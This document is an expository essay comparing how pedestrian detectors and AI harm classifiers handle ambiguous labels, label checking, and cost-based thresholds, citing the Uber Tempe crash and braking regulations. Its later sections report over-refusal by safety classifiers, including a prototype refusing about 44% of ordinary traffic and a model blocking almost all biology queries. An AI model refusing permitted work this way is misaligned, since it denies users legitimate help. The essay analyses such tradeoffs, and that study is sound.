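About half the requests in the culturally difficult part of *SEA-SafeguardBench* are labeled sensitive, so a team that removed them would lose about half its evidence on local taboos. It would lose 70% of the requests in the Tamil set and 37% of those in the Thai set. It would lose nothing from the part of the benchmark taken from general English safety datasets, because the labels there never included a "sensitive" option.

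Pruning can also leave the worst labels in place. If none of the ten labellers speaks the dialect of a friendly post, they may all misread it as abuse. Its ambiguity is then 0, and it stays in the dataset as a clear example of harassment.

Schwirten and colleagues advise teams to check which kinds of example are overrepresented among the ambiguous ones before removing any. Occlusion is easy to check in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, because labellers recorded how much of each person was hidden. Dialect and reclaimed words would be harder to tag in most harm datasets, and a labeller who doesn't know the usage couldn't tag them. A team that can't make this check would be safer keeping the ambiguous messages and the labellers' votes on them.

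### When the system has to act

Zhou and Jia count a detector's output as the sum of its matches, its unmatched boxes and its ignored boxes. In a moving car, the planning software receives all of them. When a box marks a dim figure that scoring would ignore, the software must still decide whether to drive on as though nobody were there.

Slowing down is often a good response to a figure the car can't classify with confidence. A car that slows from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour covers about 8 metres a second instead of 14, so its camera takes more pictures before it reaches the hedge, and the later ones are closer and clearer. This delays the passengers by a few seconds, and gentle slowing is much less likely to cause a rear-end collision than the full braking that SMIRK applies. But recording doubt helps only if the car responds to it sensibly. Uber's system in Tempe, for example, treated anything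 it classed as "other" as stationary.

A platform can send a doubtful message to a human reviewer, who can read the rest of the conversation. Review takes much longer than a car has to classify an object, and the platform still has to decide whether the message stays up in the meantime. A threat left up for six hours may already have frightened its target, and a warning about a riot is useless if it is held back for six hours. Review is also expensive. If 1% of a million daily messages are doubtful and each takes a minute to review, the platform needs about 167 hours of reviewers' time a day.

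As the car approaches the hedge, it will usually become clear whether the figure is a person or a post. A reviewer can often settle a possible threat similarly, by finding out who sent it and why. But if ten well-informed labellers split evenly over the joke about a religion, the reviewer only adds an eleventh opinion. Somebody at the platform has to decide beforehand whether to leave such messages up, take them down or put them behind a warning.

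## Checking labels when no instrument can settle them

An eleventh opinion on the joke about a religion doesn't show which of the first ten were right. To check a label properly, a team needs what software testers call an oracle, a way to find the right answer without relying on the judgement being tested. A laser rangefinder is an oracle for a labeller's guess that a pedestrian is 40 metres away. A colleague looking at the same photograph may well catch a slip, but she isn't an oracle because she relies on the same kind of judgement.

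### What lidar and later frames can settle

Perception teams have other evidence that can help them check some labels. Lidar can show that the dim figure beside the hedge is a solid object 1.7 metres tall rather than a shadow. A team with video can skip forward to a frame in which the car is closer to the figure. Someone still has to judge that frame, but with much better evidence than the original labeller had. In a staged scene, the team knows what the picture contains because it put everything there.

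Laser measurements, later footage and staged scenes all have limits as checks on a label. A distant pedestrian may return only a handful of laser points, and a mannequin reflects laser light about as well as a person does. The car may turn onto another road before the figure becomes clear. A staged scene contains only what somebody thought to include.

A simulator comes closest to a complete oracle. SMIRK's simulator records which pixels belong to the pedestrian, and a script turns them into a bounding box. The simulator can also work out whether the car would have hit the pedestrian if it hadn't braked. Borg and colleagues could therefore randomly vary the numbers in their test scenarios by up to 10% and still know the right response in each one.

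Even so, they show one picture in which the simulator's box is questionable. An arm is visible, along with what is probably a single pixel of the pedestrian lower down, and the box includes both. The detector drew a much smaller box, and the overlap was 0.3, below the required 0.5, so the detection counted as a false positive. The simulator had every pixel right, but someone still had to decide whether the box should extend to include a single pixel of a body.

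The woman astride her bicycle raises the same difficulty. Even if lidar measured the gap between her shoe and the road to the centimetre, she would still be a pedestrian under the one-foot rule and presumably a rider under the Cityscapes definition. Instruments can check a label only after someone has defined the boundary between classes, and only if that boundary depends on something they can measure.

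### Substitutes for an oracle

Some harm labels can also be partly checked against facts. Testers can run supposedly malicious code on an isolated computer to see whether it works, and a chemist can judge whether a recipe would produce a poisonous gas without making any. Like lidar, these checks can establish a fact but not where the category's boundary lies, so the policy's author still has to decide whether a recipe with one temperature missing counts as instructions.

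A harm label may not record whether the output would work. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of how well language models judge harmful output, human labellers could mark an answer as harmful if it showed an intent to comply, even when its code wouldn't run or its instructions would fail. That rule is sensible for testing whether a chatbot refuses, but it means that a laboratory test showing the instructions to be useless would not prove the label wrong.

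For categories such as harassment and hate speech, teams mostly rely on other people's judgement, or on a model's.

| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Expert adjudication | Whether a label follows the policy as a trained reader understands it | Whether the policy is right, or whether another expert would agree |
| Repeat labelling | How often the label changes from one person or occasion to the next | Which of two labels is right |
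| Agreement between models | Where the wording allows different readings | Whether a reading the models share is right |
| Appeals | Mistakes that somebody contested, often with context the labeller lacked | How many mistakes nobody contested |
| Laboratory or technical review | Whether code or instructions would work | How much detail counts as instructions |

Unlike a lidar measurement, an appeal can also make a label correct. Facebook had agreed to follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, so the board's decision settled how Facebook had to treat the cartoon about the Armenian genocide. But the decision gave the board members in the minority no reason to read the cartoon differently.

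Checking labels with a model is inexpensive, and companies already do it on a large scale. *Protect* (2025) describes safety classifiers whose developers had a "teacher" model review the original labels. The teacher changed about 21% of them, mostly by clearing items that had been marked as failures. The developers treat these changes as corrections, but the disagreement doesn't by itself show whether the teacher's labels or the original ones were right.

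*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared model judges with a person on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a classifier had got them wrong. The person, who labelled the images without seeing the official labels, found about 10% of those labels wrong. Two models that accept images and text put the figure at 4% and missed most of the errors the person had found, so an audit by the models alone would have understated the error rate by more than half.

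### "The labellers agree, so the label is right"

Teams often treat agreement as if it were an oracle. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. Several labellers gave an example the same label.
2. They did so independently.
3. Independent labellers seldom agree by luck or make the same mistake.
4. So the label is right.

Two labellers can agree on most messages by chance. If each flags a random 5% of messages without reading them, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of messages. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance.

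*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) compares a set of reference labels with human labels on two safety datasets. Agreement was slightly higher on WildGuardMix (93.0%) than on PKU-SafeRLHF (92.0%), but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower (0.77 against 0.84). These figures imply chance agreement of about 70% on WildGuardMix and 50% on PKU-SafeRLHF, which makes the 93.0% less impressive than the 92.0%.

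Independence between labellers is harder to establish. If three labellers are each wrong 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three will be wrong about the same example only 0.1% of the time, but this rises to 10% if they are wrong for the same reason. Labellers who work for one team share a guide and a training session, and see the same message without the rest of the conversation. In Berlin and Swanda's experiment, mistakes such as flagging death threats with no identifiable target were common enough to decide some majority votes.

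Models can share mistakes on a larger scale. ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Guo took 66 classifiers trained on its labels and tested them on 50,000 of its images. For 1,892 of the images, none of the 66 gave the official label. People had already relabelled all 50,000. Among the 1,892, the official label was wrong for 61% of the images they could decide on, so the lack of any match was a good sign that a label was wrong.

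But 204 of the images showed a single object with a correct label, and none of the 66 classifiers predicted that label. A team that threw out every label no model predicted would have thrown out these correct ones too. Adding a 67th classifier with the same training would probably not have helped much. Models from one family share biases, which is why Berlin and Swanda compare models from different vendors.

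Agreement among labelers can show that a label is correct when people's reactions define the class. If a forum defines rude comments as those that most of its members find rude, agreement among a fair sample of members directly measures whether a comment fits the definition. When a written rule defines the class, agreement is evidence that a label is correct only to the extent that the team has ruled out a shared misreading of the rule.

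### A label can be reliable and measure the wrong thing

A label is reliable if the same example gets the same label each time. It is valid if it measures what the team meant to measure. A speed camera that always reads 10 kilometres an hour too high is reliable but not valid, and drivers who were under the limit will be fined.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examines 41,944 prompt-response pairs from seven language models. At least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe, and only 8.5% of the prompts got a harmful response from any model.

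Ten labellers could agree on every malicious prompt in that collection, and their labels would still be a poor guide to whether the user received anything harmful, though they might show who is asking for harmful things. Validity depends on what the label is for, so a team can't establish it by collecting more labels of the same kind. Repeat labelling and agreement between models both measure reliability instead.

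Reliability still matters because when annotators give the same item different labels, at least some of those labels must be wrong, whatever the team meant to measure.

### How contradictory labels limit a detector's score

LVIS is a large detection dataset with 1,203 classes of object. Two people separately labelled 5,000 of its images under the same guidelines, which allowed Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024), in *Label Convergence*, to ask how well a person would score if she were a detector:

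1. They took one person's boxes as the ground truth and the other's as a detector's output, swapping the roles at random.
2. They gave every box a confidence of 0.99, because people don't supply scores.
3. They calculated mean average precision (mAP) as they would for a detector.
4. They repeated this on 1,000 random samples of 500 images each.

The average was about 65 out of 100, and 95% of the samples fell between roughly 62.63 and 67.52. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst call this limit "label convergence". The best detector at the time scored 66.8. If two careful people score about 65 against each other, a detector as good as either of them should also score about 65, and a higher score is hard to interpret as better detection.

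Two people labelled the same kitchen photograph differently. One drew separate boxes for neighbouring cupboards, while the other drew a single box around them. One included a drawer that the other left out, and one labelled a window as a cupboard. Looking more closely would have helped avoid the mistake about the window, but only a rule could have settled whether to include the drawer.

A detector can exceed this limit. If most of the labellers include the drawer, the detector can learn to include it too, and so score higher than two randomly chosen people would against each other. The range describes samples of 500 images and would probably be narrower for the full 5,000. Experts don't necessarily agree more than other people. For a set of chest X-rays labelled by radiologists, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst estimate a limit of only 44 to 50, using a less direct method and a more lenient standard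 for overlap.

They study only images and think language differs significantly because it is inherently ambiguous. The calculation would carry over to harm labels fairly easily. A team could score one labeller's flags against another's and treat the result as a rough limit for its classifier. But a score above the limit would mean something different. A detector that beats the limit on LVIS may have learned how most labellers handle drawers, whereas a hate speech classifier that beats its limit may have learned what most labellers consider hateful.

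### Relabelling the difficult prompts in WildGuardMix

Ferrao and colleagues had six students relabel prompts from WildGuardMix without showing them the original labels. To find difficult prompts, the researchers trained three models on a tenth of the collection's English training data, then kept prompts from the remaining data whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. The students wrote down what the user seemed to want and then chose one of four labels, from "completely safe" to "completely harmful". The researchers later reduced the four labels to two.

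Of the 1,275 prompts that remained, 72.5% kept their original label, 15.2% changed from safe to harmful, and 12.3% changed from harmful to safe. Adversarial prompts, which disguise a request, for example as part of a story, changed from safe to harmful much more often than other prompts (18.7% compared with 7.0%). Ferrao and colleagues suggest that the disguise misled the automated labelling more than it misled people.

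The researchers went looking for doubtful prompts, so these figures don't mean that 27.5% of WildGuardMix is mislabelled. Such selection can make a large difference. In Guo's results, 11.1% of ImageNet's labels were wrong overall, compared with 61% among the images that every classifier missed. The 93.0% agreement in *Regime-Conditional Verification* suggests that labels for ordinary WildGuardMix examples are much more stable, though it compares different sets of labels.

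The new labels may also be wrong. Where several students labelled the same prompt, their agreement was moderate (kappa of 0.55), and the median time per prompt was 57 seconds. However, a classifier trained on the new labels scored slightly better on held-out data than one trained on the old labels for the same prompts (F1 of 0.811 against 0.800), which is mild evidence for the new labels.

Relabelling ordinary photographs gives uncertain results too. Two teams have relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. One team's labels imply that 11.1% of the official labels are wrong, and the other's imply 15.7%. For 14% of the images, the two teams' labels disagree about whether the official label is right.

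### What happens to published scores

A classifier that matched every one of the students' labels would agree with the original labels on only 72.5% of these prompts. If such prompts made up a tenth of a test set and the classifier matched correct labels on the rest, it would score about 97% overall. A worse classifier that had learned the original labels' mistakes could score higher.

For yes-or-no labels, there is a simple formula for the effect when the label errors have nothing to do with the classifier's own errors. If a is the classifier's true accuracy and e is the share of wrong labels, then

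measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

With a = 0.95 and e = 0.10, the measured accuracy is 0.86. The second term counts the classifier's mistakes on mislabelled examples, which are scored as correct. In practice the classifier's errors and the label errors are often related, since the same people or models usually label the training and test sets, and this can make the measured accuracy too high.

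Bad labels don't always change a ranking much. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that an earlier model couldn't classify, and Guo found that 32% of its ImageNet images had no correct label among the accepted answers. Scoring models against corrected answers changed the best model's accuracy by only about one point and moved models in the top ten by at most two places. A one-point change can still matter, because developers often advertise leads of a point or two.

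Some developers check a benchmark's labels only where their own classifier disagrees with them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on two small safety classifiers, reviews their remaining failures and concludes that most of the harmful prompts they seemed to miss were mislabelled. *GLiGuard* (2026), a report on another classifier, inspects a sample of that classifier's errors and infers that its true false-positive rate is lower than the benchmarks indicate.

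The developers may well be right about each label they checked, but a review limited to disagreements can only raise a score. Suppose a test has 1,000 messages, 100 of them mislabelled, and a classifier agrees with 900 of the labels. The developers review the 100 disagreements, find that the label was wrong in 50, and raise the reported accuracy from 90% to 95%. The other 50 wrong labels are among the 900 that the classifier agreed with, so it was wrong about those messages. Its true accuracy is therefore the original 90%. A fair review would include a random sample of the agreements, preferably with the classifier's answers hidden from the reviewers.

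### How SMIRK's safety case defends its labels

A safety case has to give someone outside the project a reason to trust the labels. Borg and colleagues start from the claim that SMIRK's data is good enough for developing and testing the detector. They divide this claim into two narrower ones, that the data requirements are the right ones and that the data meets them. They support the second with evidence that the data is relevant, complete, balanced and accurate.

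Accuracy has three requirements:

- every box must include the whole pedestrian;
- no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would do so;
- every pedestrian must have a correct label.

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) derives these requirements from what the car has to do. The car must know a pedestrian's position to within 50 centimetres. If a labeller's box left out an outstretched arm, a detector could match the box and appear to meet this limit while breaking it. The 10% rule stops labellers from drawing enormous boxes to avoid leaving anything out, which would make empty road look occupied.

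Borg and colleagues call the accuracy of SMIRK's labels "implicit" because the simulator supplied them. They also checked a sample by hand and ran automatic tests, such as checking that every box lies inside its image. Gauerhof and colleagues assessed a public dataset of real street videos, where no simulator could supply the labels. They found no information about how the dataset's makers had checked the boxes against the ground truth, so they couldn't show that it met the accuracy requirements.

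Engineers from a separate company then tested SMIRK's detector on images not used to develop it. This guards against a detector that has memorised its training images, but not against wrong labels, because the test labels came from the same simulator.

Accurate labels also can't make up for missing examples. SMIRK's only examples of non-pedestrians were empty road and simple shapes such as cones and cylinders, and Borg and colleagues warn that this limits their validity. Even if every label were correct, the detector would still have had no examples of cyclists or mannequins.

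### Writing the same argument for a harm classifier

Much of this structure would suit a harassment classifier. A team could show that its messages are relevant by confirming that they come from the platform and languages the classifier will serve. It could show balance by counting the messages in each dialect and those that mention each group, if labellers had recorded both. Completeness is harder to show, but the team could at least list the situations its policy covers, such as quotation, fiction and threats without a named victim, and show that it has examples of each.

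No simulator can supply the correct label, so the requirement that every label be correct needs rewriting. A workable version would require each label to follow a stated edition of the policy, as a named panel reads it. The panel could check this by relabeling a random sample without seeing the original labels. If it found no errors in 300 labels, the error rate would probably be below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of finding none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team would have to sample flagged and unflagged messages separately, because if only 1% of messages are harassment, a single sample of 300 would contain about three of them.

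A team can also write messages to order, the closest equivalent to staging a scene. For every harmful subcategory in its policy, the HaloGuard team had a model generate harmless prompts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. The label is then known from the instructions, much as SMIRK's labels are known from the script. These labels are less certain than a simulator's, though, because a simulator told to draw a pedestrian draws one, while a model asked for a harmless question about poisons may write a harmful one. Someone therefore has to check the prompts. Like SMIRK's cones and cylinders, generated prompts also tend to be too clean and uniform, which inflates apparent accuracy, as *HaloGuard 1.0* acknowledges.

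Testing by a separate team would also work for harm classifiers, and it could be stricter than it was for SMIRK because the testers could commission fresh labels instead of reusing the developers' own. Deriving label requirements from a hazard would be harder. Gauerhof and colleagues could start from a car that has to brake and work out how accurately the edge of a box must be drawn, but nobody has a comparable way to work out how many wrong harassment labels a platform can tolerate.

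Establishing validity would also require someone to defend the policy itself. A team could record its reasons for each rule and the objections of the people affected, but the panel's agreement couldn't replace either. SMIRK's definition of a pedestrian was only a list of figures in a simulator's catalogue, but its developers had another way to test whether the system worked. They ran 25 scenarios with a pedestrian in the car's path and checked whether the car hit anyone. It did in two, both of which began with the pedestrian 20 metres away or less. By contrast, a platform that removes a threat seldom learns what would have happened if it had left the threat up.

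## The costs of errors and the choice of threshold

Even a classifier trained on well-checked labels only estimates the probability that a dim figure is a person or that a message is a threat. Someone has to decide how high the estimate must be before the car brakes or the platform removes the message. That decision depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, and the labels don't include this information.

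### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that an example belongs to the class, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. A system that acts is wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If missing a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, the threshold for braking is a pedestrian probability of 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. A car using this threshold would brake for a shape that was 98% likely to be a shadow and 2% likely to be a pedestrian.

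Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general form of the rule and applies it to credit card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20 by annoying the customer. Approving a payment earns 2% of the amount if it is legitimate and loses all of it if it is fraudulent. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%.

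A single threshold for a whole class is a simplification, because some errors within a class do more harm than others. Hitting a pedestrian at 60 kilometres an hour is far worse than hitting one at 10. Similarly, missing a death threat that includes a home address is worse than missing a vague insult, though a platform may file both under harassment.

The rule needs calibrated probabilities. About 30% of the figures that a calibrated detector scores at 0.3 are people. Many models rank examples well but give scores that are too close to 0 or 1. For one common family of such models, Elkan recommends finding the best threshold by experiment instead of treating the scores as probabilities.

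Calibration can also fail when a class is rarer in use than in training. Suppose half the messages in a training set are harmful, and the classifier gives a new message a score of 0.95, which is odds of 19 to 1. If only 1 message in 10,000 is harmful in real traffic, the odds shrink to 19 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.19%. A company that trusted the score would block the message, even though the true probability is well below the 1% threshold.

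The harm from each kind of error must also be measured in the same unit. A carmaker can at least compare injuries from hitting pedestrians with injuries from rear-end collisions, but an AI company has to compare a chemist's wasted afternoon with a small chance of helping someone poison a crowd. If its estimate of the second harm is ten times too low, its threshold will be about ten times too high.

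### Rare messages and busy streets

Suppose 1 message in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. In a million messages, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 1.9% of its flags are correct.

That can still be worthwhile. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a wrong flag, the 95 catches save 9,405 units and the wrong flags cost about 5,000. But a message that barely crosses the threshold is less likely to be harmful than the average flagged message, so the company might save more with a higher threshold.

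On a busy street, perhaps one in five objects a detector examines is a pedestrian. With the same two error rates, about 98% of its pedestrian detections would be right.

A car also gets more evidence with each camera frame. Each independent flag from this classifier multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.005 = 190. For something as rare as the harmful messages, one flag raises the probability from 0.01% to 1.9%, a second raises it to 78%, and a third to above 99%. Real frames are not fully independent, since a poster of a woman looks like a woman in all of them, but a pedestrian's movement over half a second can distinguish her from a poster. Running a classifier again on the same message adds no evidence, although later messages in the conversation may help.

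### Delayed braking in Tempe

Uber's test vehicle in Tempe kept changing the woman's class, but according to the NTSB it never classed her as a pedestrian, because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and Uber's design did not allow for jaywalkers. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. It could still use her speed to predict that she would cross, but only if it consistently classed her as a pedestrian. Assuming that people cross only at crosswalks has much the same effect as setting the base rate for jaywalking near zero, so that even strong evidence that someone is jaywalking leaves the estimated probability low.

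1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the system began the one-second delay that Uber had introduced because of false alarms. The car was travelling at about 43 miles an hour, so it covered roughly 19 metres during the delay. Uber had also limited how hard the system could brake. If braking within that limit could not prevent a collision, the system would not brake hard to make the collision less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

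Uber had some reason to worry about unnecessary braking. In the about 18 months before the crash, its test vehicles were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The figures don't separate the cases that followed a false alarm.

The delay seemed acceptable because Uber expected the human operator to take over in an emergency. If an alert person catches most of the software's misses, each miss is less likely to cause harm, and a higher threshold makes sense. NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But while the car was moving, this operator looked down towards where she had put her phone 34% of the time.

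The car's maker, Volvo, had fitted its own collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies thought the radars might interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. The system avoided the collision in 17 versions and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

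A mistaken warning does much less harm than mistaken hard braking, so a car can give a warning on weaker evidence. Uber's system gave no alert when it started to withhold braking. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's systems available while its own system was driving. It also let its own system brake as hard as the limit allowed, even when a collision was unavoidable.

### The US rule on automatic braking

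The US standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, tests for both kinds of error. According to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the system must work at speeds between 10 and 145 kilometres an hour for a vehicle ahead, and between 10 and 73 kilometres an hour for a pedestrian. In track tests, the car must avoid hitting the dummy vehicle or pedestrian.

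The standard also has two false activation tests. The car drives over a steel trench plate in one and between two parked vehicles in the other. US federal regulations define the trench plate as a rectangular plate that temporarily covers unsafe pavement, often at roadworks. It is a sensible choice because metal reflects radar strongly. The car fails either test if the system adds braking of 0.25 g or more, about a quarter of what good tyres can achieve on a dry road.

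These tests cover two well-known causes of ghost braking, but they can't measure how often a car brakes unnecessarily in a year of driving. Neither test involves a mannequin, a poster or a reflection. A carmaker could pass both and still choose a threshold that annoyed customers with unnecessary braking every week, or one that missed people in situations the track tests don't cover.

The standard's future is uncertain. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued it in May 2024 and gave carmakers until September 2029 to comply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group for carmakers, petitioned a federal appeals court to review it. In April 2026, Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the litigation, further regulatory action and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure whether, when or in what form the rule would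 take effect.

### How often deployed classifiers refuse

Anthropic has published several refusal rates for the classifiers that guard its Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first versions, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one.

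| System | Effect on ordinary Claude traffic |
|---|---|
| 2025 prototype, all four kinds of weapon | About 44% refused |
| 2025 improved method, same rules as the prototype | About 1.74% false positives |
| 2025 improved method, chemical weapons only | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |
| 2026 system | 0.05% flagged |

The prototype was designed to prioritize catching attacks over everything else, and it refused too many requests to be practical. Sharma and colleagues later improved it, partly by changing the class definition. They greatly expanded the list of harmless content, such as high-school chemistry, from which they generated training examples. They also used more varied training data and reset the thresholds.

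The rise of 0.38 points represents about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes it as not statistically significant. The 2026 figure comes from running the classifiers on real traffic without letting them block anything. It counts all flags, including correct ones, but most were probably wrong. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a perfect classifier would flag 100 per million. These classifiers flagged 500 per million, so at least 80% of their flags would be false.

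An average over all traffic also doesn't show which topics are refused most often. Sharma and colleagues report that the increase in false positives was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so a chemistry teacher could be refused regularly while a novelist never is.

In 2025, Sharma and colleagues capped false positives, for example at an extra 0.5% on longer conversations from WildChat, and chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those caps. This let them avoid putting a number on the harm from a catastrophic attack, but the thresholds still imply one. If 1 in 500 of the conversations just above the threshold is harmful, the threshold implies that a miss is about 499 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

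The 2026 system makes false positives less harmful instead. Like OpenAI's chain of classifiers for biology and self-harm, it has a first stage that uses little compute and passes anything suspicious to a better classifier. Since a false positive at the first stage only uses some extra computing time, the threshold there can be very low. In an early version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second classifier, which Cunningham and colleagues had set to flag only 0.1% of WildChat when used alone. Volvo's system follows the same logic by warning early and braking later.

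Anthropic accepted many more false positives when it launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at first, because misuse could be catastrophic and the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. The blocked queries included a "safety margin" of questions that were very likely harmless. A less capable model, Opus 5, answered blocked queries, so a student asking about cell division still got an answer.

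In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained it, which cut these switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Raising the threshold would also have reduced false positives, but the classifier would have missed more harmful content. A better definition can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content. It still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists gained less than students and patients.

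By contrast, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new cybersecurity classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the two differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive in Mythos, mainly in those two fields.

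The threshold rule supports treating these users differently for two reasons. A wrongful refusal harms a vaccine laboratory more than someone who is merely curious, so the laboratory should have a higher threshold. The same request is also less likely to be malicious if it comes from an organisation Anthropic has vetted. Suppose a question about growing a virus has a 2% chance of being malicious when it comes from the general public. If malicious requests are 100 times rarer among vetted organisations, the chance falls to about 0.02%. With a threshold of 1%, Anthropic should block the question for the public and answer it for the laboratory.

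That calculation uses a formula from Elkan for adjusting a probability to a new base rate. The formula assumes that harmful requests look the same in both groups, and that harmless requests do too. This may not hold for biologists, since a malicious insider at a laboratory would write like a colleague. The vetting also has to work, because someone using a stolen account would get the permissive safeguards too.

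Pedestrians can't apply for a different threshold, but a car could vary its threshold by place. It could brake on weaker evidence outside a school, where children are common and may run into the road.

### Who bears the false positives

Suppose a platform's classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages in most people's English and 1% of those in a minority dialect. If the dialect accounts for a tenth of the harmless messages, the overall rate is 0.55%, which looks almost as good as 0.5%. But someone who sends 50 harmless messages a day in the dialect is wrongly flagged about every two days, compared with about every four days for others who send as many.

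Differences of this size are realistic. Sap, Card and colleagues found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers drew their attention to its dialect, so a better labelling guide could have reduced some of the bias. Classifiers can also wrongly flag minority speech because of its subject. GPT-4, for example, wrongly flagged replies to antisemitism more often than replies to other kinds of hatred.

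A lower threshold adds to this burden by flagging messages with only slightly suspicious scores. If the classifier tends to give a dialect slightly higher scores, many of these will be ordinary messages in that dialect. The platform could recalibrate the scores for each dialect, but it would have to infer how its users speak, which some would reasonably resent. Recalibration also relies on labels, so if the labellers misread friendly banter as abuse, the corrected scores will reproduce their mistake.

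In driving, false positives and false negatives mostly harm different people. A false alarm can make the car brake needlessly, which annoys its passengers and may cause the driver behind to hit it. A miss can injure pedestrians, who didn't choose the car or its settings. Similarly, a chatbot's wrongful refusals affect its users, while a weapon it helps someone build may harm people who have never used the chatbot. In both cases, the company hears from annoyed customers far more often than from the people a miss would harm. A company that counted only complaints would therefore set its threshold for braking or refusing too high.

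But that pressure doesn't protect every customer equally. If a minority makes few of the complaints, the company may reduce the average false positive rate without reducing the rate for that minority.

### Charging for the same risk twice

A cautious team can add a safety margin when it writes the labelling guide and again when it sets the threshold. Suppose the team uses the guide to instruct labellers to mark any doubtful message as a threat, because missing a threat is so harmful. If the engineers then choose a threshold of 0.01 for the same reason, the team has counted the harm of a miss twice, even though each decision seems prudent.

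Suppose that two in every 1,000 messages of some kind are real threats, and that a miss costs 99 times as much as a wrong flag. The platform should not flag these messages, because missing the two threats would cost 198 units, whereas flagging all 1,000 messages would cost 998. But labellers following the cautious guide mark 50 in every 1,000 as threats, so the classifier learns a probability of 5%, which is above the 1% threshold, and flags them all.

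In this example, the guide has made the classifier's score 25 times the true probability. If it does the same for other messages near the threshold, a score threshold of 1% corresponds to a true probability of 0.04%. The platform then acts as though a miss were about 2,500 times as bad as a wrong flag, although nobody chose that ratio and perhaps nobody would defend it.

The same thing can happen in driving. Labellers may mark every dim shape as a pedestrian to be safe, engineers may choose a low threshold, and the team that writes the planning software may add extra braking distance around anything classified as a pedestrian. These groups may not know about each other's precautions, especially when they work for different companies.

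The opposite error is also possible. Berlin and Swanda's harassment document instructs labellers not to flag a conversation if they doubt that it meets every part of the definition. A company that trained a classifier on those labels and then chose a high threshold to protect its users from false positives would be guarding against them twice.

Labellers can avoid this by recording their best judgement, or their doubt, and leaving the costs of errors to whoever sets the threshold. This also makes the costs easier to revise. If a team decides that a miss is only 50 times as bad as a false alarm, it can change the threshold without having to relabel the data, as it would if it had built its caution into the labels.

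### Who may set the costs

Uber itself chose the one-second delay used in Tempe, and the people crossing the road had no say in it. The braking standard makes part of such decisions public. A government agency publishes its requirements and reasons, carmakers can challenge them in court, and voters can elect a government that changes them. This process can leave a rule in doubt for years, as the current dispute shows. The standard also sets only a minimum, so each carmaker still decides how readily its cars brake in most situations.

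Anthropic likewise decided for itself how much inconvenience to biologists was acceptable, although it asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback on the rewritten rules before retraining the classifier. One argument for letting companies make the first decision is that they have the traffic data and can correct a bad threshold within weeks. But a company also gains customers by refusing less, while a catastrophic miss would mostly harm other people.

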